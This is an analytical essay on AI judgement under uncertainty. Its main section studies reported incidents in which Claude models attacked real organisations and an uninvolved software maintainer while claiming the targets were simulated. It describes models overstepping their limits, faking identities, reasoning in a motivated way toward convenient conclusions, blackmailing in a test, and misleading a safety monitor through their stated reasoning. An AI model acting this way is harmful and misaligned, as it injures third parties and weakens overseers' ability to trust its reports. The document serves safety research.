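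None of these studies tests whether the list changes a model's judgements. Several include Claude models, with mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely than five other models in the gambling task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues had rank countries. But models from different companies differ in many ways besides their written principles, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. A fairer test would run the seven steps on two versions of the same model, one trained with the sentence about how many people are affected and one trained without it.

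### Copying human valuations or correcting them

Even a model that weighed numbers perfectly might not suit its users. Marks and Vollberg describe this problem for financial decisions. An AI agent that maximises expected value will take risks that many people would hate, because the pain of losing £1,000 can be much greater than the pleasure of winning it. An agent that copies its user's preferences will make choices that are not rational by the usual standard. An agent that relies on its own ratings will make choices that fit nobody's preferences, because it overrates gains.

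Copying seems right in most cases when the money is the user's own. The user has to live with the loss, and the distress is part of what makes it bad. If a cautious investor would lose sleep over a risky portfolio, the agent has a reason not to buy it.

This argument does not apply to harm done to other people. If a model copied the newspaper reader's weak response to numbers when allocating water purifiers, the victims would suffer because of the reader's limitation. The model still needs information about that limitation for other purposes, such as predicting how the public will respond to an appeal.

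A model should be cautious about correcting people mainly because it may be correcting a moral view. A model used by millions of people could spread one side of the dispute about headaches and deaths. It can avoid this by correcting only what is an error on every moral view. For example, if a user's offer changes when the same people are regrouped, the model can point this out and ask which amount the user meant.

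## Testing whether an AI system discounts harm it believes to be simulated

An AI model that attacks a computer because it believes the computer is part of an exercise will do real harm if it is wrong. This happened several times in 2026 during security tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Later experiments suggest that false belief was only part of the problem. One model, Claude Mythos 5, gave poor reasons for calling its targets simulated. It also often kept attacking in situations where, if asked, it said a real person would be harmed.

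Someone playing a shooting game can correctly tell herself that it is just a game and nobody is being shot, but an AI model can use the same excuse when the harm is real.

### Two beliefs that distort tests

Simulation awareness is a model's stated belief that the people or systems it acts on are not real. Evaluation awareness is its stated belief that someone is testing its conduct. Despite the word "awareness", either belief can be false, and a model can hold one without the other. During a hacking exercise, for example, it might believe the target company is fictional without suspecting that anyone is checking whether it follows the rules.

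A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model thinks its targets are unreal, because it may do things to them that it would not do to real ones. A model that thinks its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test.

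Researchers usually judge whether a model believes harm is simulated by reading its chain of thought, the text it generates while working out what to do. This evidence is imperfect because the chain of thought doesn't include everything that affects the model's behaviour.

### Three real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In such an exercise, a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

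The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but went on attacking. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The software ran on 15 real systems.
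- **An internal research model** treated its targets as part of the exercise for most of its run, but stopped after concluding that one of them was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models. It was cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

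A longer assessment that Anthropic published in September was less encouraging. Anthropic had rerun the research model from the point where the model recognised a real company. It backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been lucky. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task. The command to quit did not work, and the model went on to break into a third party's system.

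### Whether the belief controls the action

A model that writes "this is a simulation" and then attacks may be acting on that belief, or it may have produced the belief to fit what it was already doing. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the evidence about whether the situation is real and checking whether the model's actions change along with its statements. Anthropic did this by editing the records of the incidents it had disclosed in July and restarting the models partway through, with simulated responses so that nobody could be hurt.

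The research model's behaviour depended on whether it believed its environment was real. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it backed down every time. It backed down in 14% of reruns with a neutral statement, and never with a statement that the environment was simulated. This is the clearest case of a model discounting harm because it believes the harm is simulated.

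Mythos 5's actions depended less on what it said it believed. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. An explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry the plan out.

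Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, saying so 89% of the time when asked, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the site (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

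A test that only measured whether a model could recognise a real target would have missed much of the danger. Opus 4.7 would have passed it, and Mythos 5 would have passed some versions. Tests also need to vary whether the model has permission, and to record what it does as well as what it says.

### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a separate incident in July. During an exercise, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project run by a real, uninvolved person, and invented identities to persuade that person to accept it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

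This incident is harder to blame on a misconfiguration because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. But The Record reported that AISI accepted that its own design choices had "to some degree" made the incident possible. In its first account, AISI described the evidence about what the model had believed as "a mixed picture".

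Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the incident in more detail for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed language that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.

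The researchers started a model from each edited summary and either let it continue the task or asked it about the maintainer. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for 225 runs per model. A separate tool simulated the outside world.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

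All of the seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

People's judgments about harm also differ from their actions, but experiments on people often compare a short description with a much richer situation. Here, the question and the task started from the same summary, so the gap is harder to attribute to a difference in starting information.

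One remaining difference is that a question about harm directs the model's attention to harm, while the task directs it to the flag, so some of the gap may be due to inattention. Models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. An experiment by Anthropic also supports this explanation. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

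### Whether the reasoning was motivated

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must have set up the maintainer as a target. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

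Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model in the comparison, and each of these reasons supported the conclusion that would let it continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

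The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because honest mistakes would have leaned the same way. The maintainer was real, so a model could have good reasons to conclude this, but would need bad reasons to conclude that the maintainer wasn't real.

The change over time is more persuasive. In 25 runs with all the clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those runs, but not its reasoning. It judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of a link in only one.

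Anthropic found a similar change in its own incident. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident, one item at a time. The copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%. Part of this difference may be reasonable, since the copies had not seen the earlier context, including the false assurance that there was no internet access.

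These results led Anthropic to revise its July view. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and partly to recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. Its readings of the models' internal activity weakly suggest that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

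The operational explanation is still partly right, because the three organisations would have been safe if the exercises had been offline. But a faulty set-up does not explain why Mythos 5 ignored corrections in AISI's reruns.

A model may have innocent reasons for saying that a situation is simulated. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, so this is usually a good guess, and a model that has written it several times may also repeat it for consistency. Researchers could test this explanation with a task where believing that users are simulated creates more work. For example, they could ask a model to warn users about a security flaw but let it skip any user who is real. A model with a general habit of calling people simulated should still do so here, while one that reasons toward whatever lets it finish quickly should start concluding that the users are real.

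### Rates across eight models

To find out whether the incident was isolated, AISI built 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack someone outside the scope of its task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target. It also includes results from a similar Anthropic test that counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving someone.

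| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Main stated reason for not attacking (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | Out of scope or harmful |
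| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Practical obstacles |

Both tests rank Mythos 5 as the worst model, but they differ greatly on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's broader definition of harm probably explains part of the difference. The AI model running Anthropic's test also tried to provoke misconduct, which should raise the rates. Neither test estimates how often these models would attack anyone in ordinary use.

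Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but they gave different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. But newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising such tests.

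GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack targets it thought were real. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks were still outside its instructions, and a model that attacks whenever it thinks the world is fake is safe only if it never mistakes a real environment for a fake one.

Anthropic's test has the same weakness. Every run in which a Claude model did severe harm included a statement that something in the environment was fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

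### A threshold for acting under uncertainty

A model that cannot be sure whether its target is real needs a way to decide how much doubt is too much. Let p be the probability that the target is real and has not agreed to the attack. Let B be the benefit of going ahead, and H the harm if the target is real. The average value of going ahead is:

B − p × H

Suppose an attack has a benefit B and would cause harm H if the target is real, which has probability p. If refusing has a value of zero, the model should refuse whenever p is greater than B / H. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100, the threshold is 1%. A model that is 95% sure its target is simulated should therefore still refuse, because the 5% chance that the target is real makes the expected harm 5, which is five times the benefit.

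In one of Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 gave this same figure, a 5% probability that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called the number a lazy hedge and lowered it to "1 to 2% or less". It added, more reasonably, that its next step was only preparation for the harmful act. When the researchers asked this question after Mythos 5 had acknowledged some chance of real harm, in 56% of cases it went back to claiming certainty that the harm wasn't real, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

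The formula offers no protection if the model lowers its estimate of p whenever a higher value would rule out an action. A developer could instead set a fixed rule for severe actions that doesn't depend on the model's estimate, such as requiring explicit permission for each target.

Underestimating H is just as dangerous. Suppose an attack would harm 10,000 people if they were real, and the harm to each is as large as the attack's total benefit. The model should refuse if the probability that they are real is above a threshold of 0.01%. If its concern grows with the number of victims to the power of 0.2, it will treat the harm as about 6 times the benefit instead of 10,000 times, and its threshold will rise to about 16%. It would then go ahead despite a 10% chance that all the victims were real.

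Asking someone is often better than either attacking or refusing. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, the answer is reliable and the probability of a real target is 5%, then asking first has an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, compared with −4 for attacking immediately. But when the Claude models attacked the three organisations, Anthropic wrongly thought the exercises were offline, so a simple question might have brought false reassurance. A model should also report the evidence that made it doubtful.

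### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which systems it may attack. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have prevented the incidents it disclosed in July. But AISI's simulated exercises specified a target, and Mythos 5 still tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs. Reminders lose much of their effect within a few turns, so it would make sense to repeat them before any action that could reach an outside system.

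Models also need a way to quit a broken task. When Anthropic told the research model that it could do so without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. When it was given the same option later, while deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit in only 40% of reruns.

Training can make a model more likely to give up. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. Employees preferred another version, which was trained without those tasks and penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released that version but now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

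Automatic monitors should judge what a model does without relying on its explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the malicious software incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning isn't always better, since the same monitor seems to have caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

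An AI system that treated every scenario as real would refuse too much legitimate work. Security researchers need models to attack simulated systems to learn what a criminal could do with those models, and novelists need characters who commit crimes. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic counts refusing to engage with "clearly hypothetical scenarios, fiction, or thought experiments" as a fault. But it also says that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to, and that honesty partly means "refusing to deceive yourself".

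The model can meet both aims by considering what would happen if its belief were false. A scene in which a character robs a bank takes no money from anyone, even if the bank exists, but an attack on a computer harms its owner if the computer is real. The threshold therefore allows most fiction and restricts actions that could affect outsiders. Security tests can also go ahead, as long as the testers name the targets, have permission to attack them and keep the exercise offline.

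Better tests may still teach models to recognise tests. Checking how models behave during real work avoids some of this problem, and simulation awareness occurs there too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% that OpenAI reported for its internal use of its models.
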